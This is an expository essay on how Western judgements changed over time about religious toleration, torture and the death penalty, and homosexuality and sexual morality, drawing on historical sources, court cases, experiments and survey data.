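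### Castellio, Bayle and Locke

Most early defenders of toleration were devout Christians who argued from premises their opponents shared. In 1553 the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician, for denying the Trinity, and the reformer John Calvin approved. Sebastian Castellio, who had once run a school in Geneva, responded with *Concerning Heretics* (1554). He observed that every sect calls the others heretics, so a man who is orthodox in one city is a heretic in the next. Christians had argued about the Trinity for centuries without settling it, while everyone agreed that murder was wrong. In a later book against Calvin, he wrote that killing a man is only killing a man, not defending a doctrine. Without denying that hell existed, Castellio rejected the persecutors' claim to know who was going there.

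Pierre Bayle was a French Protestant living in Rotterdam whose brother died in a French prison in 1685, the year Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship. His *Philosophical Commentary* (1686) attacks Augustine's use of the banquet parable to justify force. Bayle argued that if God commands the true church to use force, every church will think the command is meant for it, because every church believes it is the true one. The parable would then justify Catholics and Protestants in persecuting each other.

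Bayle also held that people must follow their conscience even when it is mistaken. But some persecutors sincerely believe that God requires them to persecute, and by Bayle's rule they would do wrong by stopping. Bayle saw this problem, and commentators still disagree about whether he solved it.

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), the best known of the three works, John Locke argued that neither God nor the people had given rulers authority over souls. He also argued that rulers cannot force belief, because they can only threaten the body and threats do not change what anyone believes, and that worship without belief saves nobody. Even if threats did change beliefs, he added, most people would end up in a false church because of where they were born, since rulers disagree about religion and most of them must be wrong.

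Locke's toleration excluded churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign ruler, which many readers have taken to mean Catholics. It also excluded atheists, because he held that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark*, 2019). Bayle had already argued that a society of atheists could live decently.

### Proast's reply and the spread of toleration

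In 1690 Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied to Locke's claim that belief cannot be forced. He accepted that a threat cannot directly make anyone believe something, but he argued that it can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they have been avoiding, which may then convince them. Augustine had made the same point almost 1,300 years earlier, based on what he thought he had seen happen to the Donatists.

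Proast was probably right about this. A ruler can also ban books, exile preachers and control schools. Charlemagne forced baptism on the Saxons in the late eighth century, and within a few generations their descendants were sincere Christians. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that Proast's objection defeats Locke's argument about belief. He also complained that, in making it, Locke presented persecution as irrational and neglected the wrong it does to its victims.

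Locke wrote two long replies and had begun a third when he died. He pointed out that English law punished all dissenters, even those who had thought hard about religion, but left alone members of the Church of England who had given it little thought. A better-designed law could avoid that objection. He returned to a stronger argument, that every ruler would claim the same right to use force and most would use it to spread error. This argument works even if force can change beliefs.

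Aquinas recommended executing heretics to protect everyone else, not to convert the heretics themselves. He already thought that faith had to be voluntary, so Locke's claim that belief cannot be forced does not answer him.

Toleration spread anyway. In May 1689 the English Parliament passed the Toleration Act, months before an English translation of Locke's *Letter* appeared. Parliament wanted to keep Protestant dissenters loyal to the new king and queen, and the Act gave nothing to Catholics or to people who denied the Trinity. By the time the *Letter* became famous, England had already begun to tolerate dissent for political reasons.

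People sometimes repeat a weak argument because they like its conclusion, so the success of Locke's argument that force cannot change belief is poor evidence that reasoning brought about religious freedom. But the case for religious freedom does not depend on that argument. Another argument, that each church would claim the same right to persecute, is much harder to answer. Careful reflection might well support toleration even if it did little to bring it about.

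### Did stronger states make toleration possible?

The economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama offer a rival explanation in *Persecution and Toleration* (2019). Medieval rulers had few officials and little tax revenue, so they depended on the Church to persuade people to obey. They governed through what Johnson and Koyama call identity rules, which treat people differently according to their religion or group. In their essay for Cato Unbound, they note that guilds in Christian Spain excluded Muslims, guilds in fourteenth-century Tallinn excluded Orthodox Christians, and guilds almost everywhere excluded Jews. Rulers often let religious minorities live in their lands but could withdraw permission at any time.

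As states grew stronger, they could collect taxes and enforce rules that applied to everyone alike. They needed the Church's support less, so they had less reason to persecute its enemies. Koyama (2021) describes the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution as shocks to the older system. On this account, institutions changed first and liberal ideas spread slowly afterwards.

Iyer (2020), in *Religion and Discrimination*, notes the book's range of evidence, which includes the Black Death, the Spanish Inquisition, antisemitism and witch trials. Some of it comes from earlier statistical work. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), Johnson, Koyama and Robert Warren Anderson studied 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. The chance that a city's Jews would be persecuted was about 2 per cent in a typical five-year period, and it rose by half to one percentage point after unusually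 cold growing seasons. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor or the state was weak. Johnson and Koyama also found that witch trials became less common in French regions as the state became better able to raise taxes there.

These results suggest that strong states restrained mobs and local judges. They are weaker evidence about heresy, which rulers themselves often chose to punish. Louis XIV governed one of the most powerful states in Europe when he outlawed Protestant worship, while the loosely organised Dutch Republic let Bayle publish. Johnson and Koyama accept that a capable state can be dangerous, and discuss the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century.

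Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019), a response to their essay, argues that the shift from identity rules to general rules describes the change without explaining it. It suggests that competition among princes, cities and churches caused the change. Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church* (2019) questions whether the pattern holds beyond Catholic and Islamic lands.

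State power explains fairly well why rulers could safely stop persecuting heretics. It does not explain why ordinary people now find burning heretics horrifying rather than just unnecessary. People may have come to feel this way after generations of living peacefully beside those of other faiths. If so, habit changed their values without anyone having to persuade them.

### The Catholic Church changes its teaching

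In 1864 Pope Pius IX issued the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of eighty propositions that Catholics were to reject. One was that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion he judges true by the light of reason, and another was that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. In December 1965 the bishops at the Second Vatican Council approved *Dignitatis Humanae*, a declaration on religious freedom, by 2,308 votes to 70. It teaches that every person, including those who make no effort to find the truth, has a right not to be coerced in religious matters, within the limits of public order.

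The bishops based the declaration on beliefs the Church already held. They argued that people have a duty to seek the truth about God and can do so properly only by inquiring and assenting freely, as suits the dignity God gave them, so no government may force them. They even cited Augustine among the early theologians who taught that nobody should be forced to embrace the faith.

Catholics disagree about whether this was a reversal. John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who helped draft the declaration, thought that Church doctrine had developed, and that the nineteenth-century popes had been fighting governments that wanted to control the Church. The legal scholar John Noonan considered it a plain change of teaching and welcomed it. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre also thought the declaration contradicted earlier teaching, and rejected it for that reason. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues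 that the declaration restricts only the state. In his view, the Church still claims the authority Aquinas thought it had over people it has baptised, but has stopped asking governments to enforce it.

Pink's reading makes the new teaching consistent with the old, but even he accepts that Catholics may no longer ask the state to do what Aquinas asked of it. Events outside the Church also contributed to the change. Murray had seen Catholicism flourish in the United States without state support, and bishops from communist countries wanted religious freedom for their own people. Still, no outside power forced the new teaching on the Church, and the bishops debated it for several years in terms their predecessors would have understood.

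They also kept the value that secular societies lost, a public duty to worship God. The declaration says it leaves untouched the traditional teaching that societies, as well as individuals, have duties towards the true religion. A Catholic can therefore believe that a society owes God worship but must not punish anyone for refusing. Europe gave up both this duty and the persecution of heretics, but it could have given up only the persecution.

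### How far the change has gone

Religious freedom is far from universal. Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026) covers the latest edition of a yearly worldwide survey. It reports that people can go to prison for blasphemy (speech or conduct that shows contempt for God or sacred things) in 65 countries and be sentenced to death for blasphemy or apostasy (abandoning a religion) in 12. The previous edition, summarised in Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025), counted 91 countries with blasphemy laws of any kind, home to 57 per cent of the world's population.

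Other counts differ, partly because some include laws that never mention blasphemy by name. USCIRF (2023), a US government commission on religious freedom, listed 95 countries with blasphemy laws, while Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found 79, and 22 with laws against apostasy. In June 2026 the human rights group Jubilee Campaign said that 11 countries had the death penalty for either offence, according to The Tribune's *UNHRC urged to act against apostasy and blasphemy executions*. The group said Sudan and the United Arab Emirates had abolished the penalty for apostasy, although an undated list from Humanists International still includes the Emirates.

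The trend toward religious freedom has been uneven. Ten countries have repealed blasphemy laws since 2015, but one of them, Denmark, has since banned the "inappropriate treatment" of religious texts. Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023* (2026) rated government restrictions on religion high or very high in 58 countries in 2023, up from 40 in 2007. Views on killing heretics have reversed almost completely in Western Europe, but worldwide they have changed much less than views on slavery.

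People who defend blasphemy laws today often say that the laws prevent violence between communities. Defenders who give this reason are concerned with welfare in this life, and evidence about whether the laws reduce violence could change their minds. That evidence would not persuade someone who supports the same laws because they think blasphemy wrongs God, and only this second kind of defender still holds the value that most of Western Europe has lost.

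Argument contributed less to this change than the fame of Locke's *Letter* suggests. Castellio's arguments did not stop executions for heresy, and the English Toleration Act resulted more from politics than from philosophy. The Catholic bishops of 1965 are the best example of people reasoning from their own principles to religious freedom, but by then most Western governments had already stopped punishing heresy.

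## How public torture and execution lost approval

European authorities burned heretics in front of crowds, and they punished many other criminals publicly too. One of the most elaborate punishments took place in Paris in March 1757. That January, Robert-François Damiens, a former servant, had stabbed Louis XV with a small knife and wounded him slightly. The judges convicted him of parricide, the killing of a father, because they regarded the king as the father of his people.

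The sentence, translated in CHNM's *The Sentence against Damiens (1757)*, ordered Damiens to ask God, the king and justice for forgiveness. Executioners were then to tear at his chest, arms and legs, burn his right hand while it held the knife, and pour molten lead and boiling oil on his wounds. Four horses were to pull him apart, and the executioners were to burn his limbs and scatter the ashes. The king would take his property, and nobody could ever build on the site of his house.

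The judges had reasons for most of this. The apology gave Damiens a chance to repent before he died, and burning the hand that held the knife matched the punishment to the crime. The judges also wanted the names of his accomplices. According to the clerks' record in World History Commons' *Decree of the Parlement of Paris against Robert–François Damiens*, officials urged him again on the scaffold to name them, though he had already denied having any. The execution would also show thousands of spectators what happened to a man who attacked the king.

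Damiens's execution was unusual even in 1757. The judges copied his sentence from the one imposed in Paris on Henry IV's assassin in 1610, and French courts simply hanged most people they condemned to death. Comparing Damiens with a modern prisoner therefore exaggerates how much everyday punishment has changed.

### Beccaria's argument

Seven years later Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese nobleman in his twenties, anonymously published *Of Crimes and Punishments*, a short book against torture and the death penalty. His friend Pietro Verri had begun attacking torture the year before, as *Contractualism and Humaneness* describes. Beccaria lists what courts hoped to get from torturing a suspect, including a confession, the names of accomplices and an explanation of contradictions in his story. He then argues as follows.

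1. Nobody is a criminal until a court has found him guilty, and until then society owes him its protection.
2. If the court already has proof of his guilt, it does not need a confession, and he should suffer only the punishment that the law prescribes.
3. If it lacks proof, it may be torturing an innocent person.
4. Torture is also a bad way to find out which he is. A tough criminal can stay silent and go free, while a frail innocent man will confess to make the pain stop.
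5. So torture treats the innocent worse than the guilty. An innocent man suffers for nothing even if the court acquits him, whereas a guilty man who holds out escapes a heavier punishment.

His argument against the death penalty is separate. Beccaria held that the only purpose of punishment is to deter crime.

1. People who form a society give up as little freedom as they can in return for safety, and nobody would give others the right to kill him.
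2. The state may therefore kill a citizen only if it has to, because he threatens the government even from prison or because nothing else would deter others.
3. A punishment that lasts a long time impresses people more than one that is intense but brief. Spectators soon forget an execution, but a man doing hard labour for life is a constant reminder.
4. Fanatics and vain men can face death bravely, but few could face decades in chains.
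5. Executions work as examples only if they happen often, which requires a steady supply of serious crimes.
6. A state that kills people in order to condemn killing sets an example of cruelty.

Steps 3 to 5 are factual claims, so someone who cared only about preventing crime could accept them and change sides without changing any basic value. A person who thinks murderers deserve to die has much less reason to be persuaded by Beccaria. Aquinas had already considered what heretics deserve separately from how to protect other people from them, although Ex Urbe's *On Crimes and Punishments and Beccaria*, a historian's blog post, dates the European distinction between retribution and deterrence to Beccaria. Beccaria's innovation was to discard the question of what offenders deserve.

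Some close readers of the book rejected it. Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, a French criminal lawyer, published a reply in 1767. He said that he had as much feeling as anyone but did not shudder as the reformers did, and he thought that a great many guilty people would escape without torture.

### Why courts stopped using torture

In *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978), the legal historian John Langbein points out that medieval lawyers understood torture as a way to collect evidence, not as a punishment. Courts in continental Europe regularly used it for this purpose for about five hundred years. Langbein uses the term "fairy tale" for accounts like that of the Victorian writer James Anson Farrer, who claimed that Beccaria's "little work destroyed" the system of torture.

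Courts came to depend on torture because they had tried so hard to avoid convicting the innocent. For a serious crime, they required either two eyewitnesses or a confession. Friedman's *The Origin of the Law of Torture* quotes Langbein as saying that this standard was too high to convict anyone who committed a crime in secret and did not repent. If a single neighbour saw a man leave a murdered merchant's house with a bloody knife, that counted as only half a proof, however convincing it seemed. The court could not convict the man on that evidence, but it could torture him until he confessed.

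Langbein argues that new punishments removed the need for torture. From the sixteenth century, courts increasingly sent criminals to the galleys, workhouses or distant colonies. Judges could impose these lesser punishments without full proof, and so without forcing a suspect to confess. If this explanation is right, torture should have become rarer before philosophers turned against it, and it should have been rarest where courts could convict on weaker evidence. Both seem to be true. The University of Oregon's *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe* says that torture and executions were declining long before the eighteenth century, although Louis XVI did not finish abolishing torture in France until 1788. Frederick the Great banned most torture in Prussia in 1740, when Beccaria was two. English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, and ordinary English courts never used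 torture routinely.

The objections to torture were very old. The Roman jurist Ulpian warned in the third century that some people can endure any pain while others will say anything to escape it. Augustine acknowledged that judges tortured innocent people, but thought the judges had no choice.

When governments banned torture, some judges complained that they could no longer get the proof they needed, and many German states did not write new rules on circumstantial evidence into law until the early nineteenth century. This counts against Langbein's view that judges no longer needed confessions. In those places, at least, rulers seem to have given up something their courts still found useful.

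In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt explains the loss of approval by arguing that educated Europeans learned to sympathise with strangers, partly by reading novels. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) is told through the letters of a servant girl, and readers of every rank wept over her. Hunt thinks that people who had practised imagining the feelings of someone unlike themselves found it harder to watch a stranger being broken on a wheel. Her view would gain support if critics objected to the victim's pain as well as to the unreliability of his confession, and if the change of feeling began among people who read novels. Writers of the time do increasingly describe the pain, but it is much harder to show that novels were responsible, since the same people were also becoming richer and encountering new ideas about law and religion. Readers' sympathy also had limits,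 as many people who cried over *Pamela* took sugar from slave plantations in their tea.

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault argues that the reformers who opposed public torture wanted punishment to work better, and he doubts that kindness had much to do with the change. A public execution displayed the king's power for an afternoon, and the crowd might side with the victim or riot. In prisons, schools and barracks, officials could watch people every day and train them to behave. The book opens with the execution of Damiens and then, as Executed Today's *1757 Robert Francois Damiens discipline and punish* (2008) explains, contrasts it with the regimented prisons that appeared a few decades later. One of Foucault's examples is a timetable that sets out when young prisoners in Paris must wake, pray, work and eat.

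Beccaria preferred lifelong labour to execution because he thought it frightened people more, which fits Foucault's account well. Records of officials worrying more about unruly crowds than about the condemned man would also support it. But the timing fits less well, because prisons did not quickly replace public execution. Amsterdam opened a prison workhouse in 1596 and went on executing people in public for two more centuries, and Britain hanged people in public until 1868, long after it had built modern prisons.

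These explanations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different practices. Langbein explains why courts stopped torturing suspects, but not why they stopped dismembering convicts, which had nothing to do with proof. The end of public executions in the United States involved feelings that neither Hunt nor Foucault emphasises. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, describes how Americans from about 1830 began to find public executions appalling and to despise the people who attended them. By 1860 every northern state had moved its executions into jail yards. The states went on killing prisoners, and they gave up much of the supposed deterrent effect by hiding the executions. Respectable people may have been trying to spare their own feelings more than to protect the prisoners.

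### Would informed people reject the death penalty?

Historians can only infer what changed people's minds in the eighteenth century, but researchers have directly tested whether information changes minds about the death penalty today. Justice Thurgood Marshall prompted this research with his opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court struck down the country's existing death penalty laws by five votes to four. Marshall, who agreed with the result, thought that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable", and that information would not move those who supported it for the sake of retribution. These three claims are now called the Marshall hypothesis.

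Vidmar and Sarat (1976) ran the first test, in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They questioned 181 randomly chosen adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, gave each of them one of four essays, and then asked the same questions again. One essay argued that executions do not deter murder. Another covered discrimination, botched executions and the strain of waiting on death row. A third combined the two, and the fourth was about something else. Support fell among people who read about the death penalty, but most of them did not end up opposing it. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, call the change substantial, while Cox's review suggests that it was mostly too small to be statistically significant. People who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their views.

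The whole session took about an hour, which left little time for reflection. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, gave Canadian students a 3,500-word essay, further reading in the library and a group discussion. Opposition to the death penalty among those who received the information rose from about 33 to 71 per cent. This is the most impressive result in favour of Marshall, but the study had only 39 participants, all volunteers.

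The criminologist Robert Bohm taught a course on the death penalty at a university in Alabama. Students attended for two hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks, and studied court cases, deterrence, cost, religion, racial bias and wrongful convictions. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, compared 190 of these students with 82 who took other courses. Support fell modestly, and most of the class still favoured the death penalty at the end. Students who scored low on retribution became significantly less supportive, while those who scored high did not. The students had chosen the course, and the instructor had told them he opposed the death penalty, so some may have written what they thought he wanted to read.

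To check whether the change lasted, Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993) wrote to 120 former students two to three years after the course, and 88 per cent replied. Their general opinions of the death penalty had returned almost to where they began. Their answers to questions about taking part in a death sentence themselves had not changed significantly at any stage. In late 1999, Bohm and Vogel reached 69 of the same 120 people and found slightly more support for the death penalty than at the first follow-up (*More Than Ten Years After*, 2004). In one small study, however, Marla Sandys taught 23 students, who led many of the discussions themselves, and their views had not returned to the starting point a year later.

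The rebound is evidence against the idea that information changes moral views permanently. The students may never have really changed their minds, or they may have forgotten the arguments once they went back to families and friends who supported executions. If reflection had led them to a view that fitted their other beliefs, that view should have been more stable. But a month in a classroom is far less than the idealised reflection that philosophers have in mind, and nobody has tested anything close to that.

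Marshall's prediction about people who support the death penalty as retribution has held up better than his prediction about everyone else. Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 Californians for a 1983 paper, and most said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they were wrong about deterrence. Their views depended little on their stated factual beliefs. About 46 per cent of the death penalty's supporters already believed that the state had executed innocent people.

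Clarke, Lambert and Whitt argue that retributivists should still care about some facts, because someone who wants murderers to get what they deserve has to care whether the condemned person is a murderer. By the end of 2000, Illinois had executed 12 people and freed 13 innocent people from death row. In their small pilot study, reading about such cases slightly weakened support for the death penalty among people at every initial level of support.

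Later experiments had mixed results. Cox gave 362 students short texts about wrongful convictions, racial bias, bias against the poor, deterrence, cost, or all five. Only the texts on cost and on bias against the poor were followed by a significant change in opinion, and students' belief in retribution did not predict how much their opinions changed. Kennedy-Kollar (2008), in *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion*, gave 187 students in New York a lecture either for or against capital punishment. Supporters' views did not change after either lecture. Opponents became less opposed after both, even the one against capital punishment, so the lectures' content cannot fully explain the change.

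These experiments show that facts can change some people's judgments, usually slightly and often temporarily. They provide no evidence that a few weeks of honest study would lead Americans to agree about the death penalty.

### Opinion has moved in both directions

Gallup has polled Americans on the death penalty since 1936. Support fell to 42 per cent in 1966, when opponents outnumbered supporters. *Death Penalty Opinion in the Post-Furman Years*, by Fox, Radelet and Bonsteel, describes how support then rose from the early 1970s. It reached 80 per cent in 1994 and had fallen to 53 per cent by 2024. Someone who extended the trend from 1936 to 1966 would have expected the death penalty to have almost no support by now.

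The Supreme Court allowed executions again in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), after states had rewritten their laws. In 2003 the law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker imagined the Court reconsidering the death penalty on the fiftieth anniversary of *Furman v. Georgia*, and wrote a majority opinion and a dissent. *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* (Steiker and Steiker, 2026) returns to that exercise. The anniversary came in 2022, and the Court has not abolished the death penalty.

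The answers also depend heavily on the question. According to Verdict's *What the American People Really Think About Capital Punishment* (2021), 80 per cent of people in a 2019 survey supported execution for raping and murdering a child. But *The Misperception of Public Opinion Toward Capital Punishment* reports that majority support disappears when people can choose life imprisonment without parole together with payments to the victim's family. Many people who say they favour the death penalty may mainly want assurance that murderers are never released.

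Worldwide, the law has moved further than American opinion. Amnesty International counted 16 countries that had completely abolished the death penalty by 1977 and 113 by the end of 2024. Yet it recorded 1,518 executions in 2024, most of them in Iran. That was the highest total since 2015, and it excludes the thousands Amnesty believes China carried out. Executions in the United States rose from 25 in 2024 to more than 40 in 2025, though polls showed no increase in support for the death penalty. Afghanistan and Iran still execute some people in public.

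Meanwhile, prison has replaced the scaffold as the punishment for many crimes. American state and federal prisons held about 200,000 people in 1970 and about 1.6 million in 2009, though the number has since fallen. Around 200,000 Americans are now serving some form of life sentence, roughly as many as were in prison for any reason in 1970. Public dismemberment has lost almost all approval, execution has lost approval in some countries but not others, and imprisoning people for decades has become much more common.

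### A life sentence seen from 1750

A European of 1750 knew prisons mainly as places for debtors and people awaiting trial. He might well think it merciful that modern states imprison a murderer until he dies of old age, because the murderer keeps his limbs, eats every day and has years to repent.

But he might also think it crueller than hanging. Beccaria expected critics to say that lifelong penal servitude was as cruel as death. He admitted that its miserable moments, if combined into one, would be worse than any other punishment. He recommended it partly because it looks more terrible to spectators than it feels to the prisoner. The French revolutionaries disagreed, and their penal code of 1791 kept the death penalty, without torture, but abolished life sentences and set a maximum of 24 years. Charles Dickens visited a Philadelphia prison in 1842 and judged its solitary confinement "immeasurably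 worse than any torture of the body". In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a life sentence with no prospect of release or review is inhuman.

People who all want less suffering can disagree about whether prison is kinder than execution, partly because they disagree about facts. These include what decades of confinement are like and how a prisoner would compare them with a quick death. A shift from executions to life sentences therefore does not by itself show that anyone's basic values have changed.

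Most people today would probably refuse to execute anyone the way Damiens was executed, even if good evidence showed that tearing assassins apart in public prevented more murders than prison did. That includes many who support the death penalty and believe in retribution. They think there are things nobody should do to a person's body, whatever that person has done. Damiens's judges either did not recognise this limit or thought it did not protect someone who had attacked the king. The difference looks like a large change in basic values, although Muyart's reply suggests that hearing the arguments was not enough to produce it. Even so, the judges wanted to keep the king alive, make the criminal repent, learn the names of any accomplices and frighten the public, and a modern government would want most of the same things after someone tried to kill its leader.

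## How judgements of homosexuality and other sexual conduct changed

Judgements about sex, like American opinion on the death penalty, have moved in more than one direction. Most people in Western countries now accept sex between adults of the same sex, which their great-grandparents treated as a crime. They also condemn sex between adults and young adolescents, which respectable ancient Athenians praised and which English law permitted with girls of twelve until 1875. Because of this second change, the history of sexual morality can't accurately be described as a steady relaxation.

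### Greek, Roman and Christian rules

Classical Athenians did not divide people into homosexual and heterosexual. In *Greek Homosexuality* (1978), the classicist Kenneth Dover reconstructs their rules from vase paintings, comedies and court speeches. A man could court a boy in his teens, and the boy was supposed to respond out of admiration, never for money. The courtship was meant to end when the boy grew a beard. A citizen who had sold sex lost the right to address the assembly, and in the 340s BC the orator Aeschines ruined a political opponent by accusing him of it. Some Athenians disagreed with these customs. Plato's last work, the *Laws*, treats sex between men as contrary to nature.

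Romans judged sexual conduct mainly by status. A free man could have sex with his slaves of either sex, regardless of what they wanted, but he committed an offence if he seduced a freeborn boy. He also disgraced himself if he took the passive role with another man.

Christian preachers replaced these distinctions with one rule for everybody, which allowed sex only within marriage. They condemned sodomy, which usually meant sex between men, for various reasons. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian warned that such acts brought famine, earthquakes and plague on cities. This is a factual claim that someone would have to give up after learning what causes earthquakes.

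Aquinas had a different reason. In the *Summa Theologiae* he considers the objection that adultery and rape must be worse than "unnatural" acts because they injure another person. He replies that unnatural acts injure God, who made the order of nature. His ranking makes masturbation a graver sin of lust than rape. Discoveries about earthquakes or disease would not have changed his mind, because his argument does not depend on harm to any human being.

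Roman law and later Church law let girls marry at twelve and boys at fourteen. In 1885, after the journalist W. T. Stead exposed the sale of children to London brothels, the Criminal Law Amendment Act raised the age of consent for girls in England to sixteen. This brought English law closer to present opinion about the young, but the same Act moved it further from present opinion about gay men. A late addition by the MP Henry Labouchere made any "gross indecency" between men a crime, even in private, and a court used it to imprison Oscar Wilde ten years later.

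Consent is central to why many people today condemn sex between men and boys but accept sex between men. Greek writers claimed that a good lover improved a boy's character, while people now believe that such relationships do lasting harm. That is partly a disagreement about facts. But many people today would object even if a particular boy came to no harm, because they think he was too young to consent. For the same reason, they condemn Roman men who had sex with their slaves and see little wrong with sex between two willing men. Athenians and Romans cared more about who the partners were, and Aquinas cared more about the purpose of the act.

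### Chastity valued for its own sake

Chastity is restraint in sexual desire and conduct, which for strict Christians meant no sex outside marriage. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), explained it by its usefulness. He argued that children need their fathers' support, that men will support only children they believe are their own, and that society therefore shames women whose conduct might put paternity in doubt. If this were the whole explanation, contraception and paternity tests would have removed most of the reason for chastity without changing anyone's basic values.

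Hume noticed that people also expected chastity of women too old to have children, for whom paternity was not in question. He thought people had got used to the rule and applied it too widely. But many Christians valued chastity for its own sake. Monks and nuns gave up marriage, and in 1563 the Council of Trent, an assembly of Catholic bishops, condemned anyone who denied that virginity was better than marriage. After the sack of Rome in 410, Augustine told women whom soldiers had raped that they were still chaste, because chastity belongs to the will. He saw it as a condition of the soul, so it did not depend on certainty about paternity.

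The best evidence of how much of this disapproval survives comes from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run in the United States since 1972. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of its results up to 2024, finds that the share of Americans who consider sex before marriage always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 to 20 per cent. The share was over 70 per cent among people born in 1900 and is close to 10 per cent among those born in the 2000s. Gallup has found that acceptance of divorce, births outside marriage and sex between unmarried people has grown since 2001, though all three trends have levelled off.

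Condemnation of adultery, however, has hardly changed in fifty years and remains almost universal. Most Americans still object to sex between people aged 14 to 16, although opposition has fallen by about 15 percentage points since 2005. Religion News Service reports that even Americans who rarely attend church have become stricter about affairs while growing more accepting of gay relationships.

*Sexual morality* suggests that objections based on concrete harm last longer than those based on religion or social custom, though the survey did not collect people's reasons for their views. Adultery breaks a promise and hurts a spouse, so people who care nothing for chastity can still condemn it. Someone who values chastity would also object to an open marriage that both spouses had agreed to, but someone concerned only about broken promises would not. Many religious people still value chastity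 in their own lives, but most Western societies have stopped treating it as something everyone should aim at, much as they stopped treating worship as a public duty.

### Bentham's private case against the law

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that laws should be judged only by their effects on happiness. Around 1785 he applied this principle to sodomy, which England punished by hanging. He wrote more than sixty manuscript pages on the subject but never published them. They first appeared in full in 1978, as *Offences Against One's Self*, whose editor, Louis Crompton, calls the essay the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham had reason to be careful, because men in the pillory risked broken bones or the loss of an eye, according to *Homophobia in England, 19th-century*, a New Republic review of Crompton's later work.

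His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Punishment causes suffering, so a government needs to show that it prevents something worse.
2. When both partners are willing, the act gives them pleasure and injures nobody. If one is unwilling, the offence is closer to rape.
3. Some people said that the practice weakened men. But it was common among the Greeks and Romans, whose armies were formidable.
4. Others said that it would reduce the population. Bentham answered that celibacy does this too, so anyone who would burn sodomites for it should roast monks over a slow fire.
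5. Others feared for marriage, but Greek and Roman men went on marrying women.
6. That leaves disgust. People easily slide from disliking a practice to wanting to punish those who enjoy it, and Bentham thought dislike alone could not justify a punishment.

Steps 3 to 5 answer factual claims, so a critic who cared only about the effects on armies, births and marriages could have accepted these steps and changed their mind. Step 2 would not have persuaded Aquinas, who thought the act injured God. Bentham dismissed such views as a hatred of pleasure but did not show that the people who held them were factually mistaken.

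Bentham's conclusion does not exactly match present opinion either. He called the offence "paederasty", a word that covered men's relations with adolescent boys as well as with other men, and many of his Greek examples involved boys. A modern reader is likely to think his view of relations between adults was far ahead of its time, but to be disturbed by how casually he treated relations with boys.

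### Wolfenden, Devlin and Hart

England last hanged men for sodomy in 1835 and abolished the death penalty for it in 1861, but kept sending men to prison. In 1954, after several prosecutions of prominent men, the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the law. In its 1957 report, the committee recommended that private sex between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime, and described some private morality as "in brief and crude terms, not the law's business". It argued that immorality was not enough to make something a crime, without claiming that homosexuality was morally acceptable.

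Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, had intended to defend this principle in a 1959 lecture but changed his mind while preparing it. He argued instead that a shared morality helps hold a society together, as a shared government does. Private vice might therefore weaken society, as treason does, and the state could in principle punish either. Devlin proposed deciding which conduct was bad enough to punish by asking what an ordinary juror would feel after discussing it. He thought the state should tolerate as much as it safely could, but could act against conduct that aroused real "intolerance, indignation and disgust".

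The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a radio talk that year and at greater length in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He accepted that a society needs some shared rules, such as those against violence and fraud. But he saw no evidence that tolerating unusual sex made societies collapse, and compared Devlin's claim to Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin instead meant that a society *is* its current moral code, then any change in that code would destroy one society and create another. Nobody would say that England perished because its people came to accept divorce. Hart also argued that distress at the thought of what others do in private cannot justify punishing them, since people would then be free to do only what nobody minded.

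Parliament followed the committee's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, but public morality did not change soon afterwards. In 1987, after the arrival of AIDS, 64 per cent of people in the British Social Attitudes survey called sexual relations between adults of the same sex "always wrong". Hart's argument may have helped change the law, but it gave people no reason to change that opinion, because it was meant to persuade even those who thought homosexuality immoral.

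### Fifty years of survey answers

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about same-sex relations since 1973, and its *homosex* page lists how many people chose each answer. Among those who gave one of the four standard answers, about 11 per cent said in 1973 that such relations were "not wrong at all". The figure was still only 13 per cent in 1990, but it had reached 57 per cent by 2018 and 62 per cent by 2021.

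Support for same-sex marriage in the General Social Survey rose just as fast, from 11.8 per cent in 1988 to 67.5 per cent in 2022, according to Rosenfeld (2023), *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes in the question about marriage*. From 2006 to 2018, interviewers accidentally left the word "should" out of the question, so they asked whether gay couples "have the right to marry" rather than whether they should have that right. Rosenfeld uses only the years with the correct wording and still finds a change of almost 56 points, compared with an average of under nine points across 504 attitudes in the survey.

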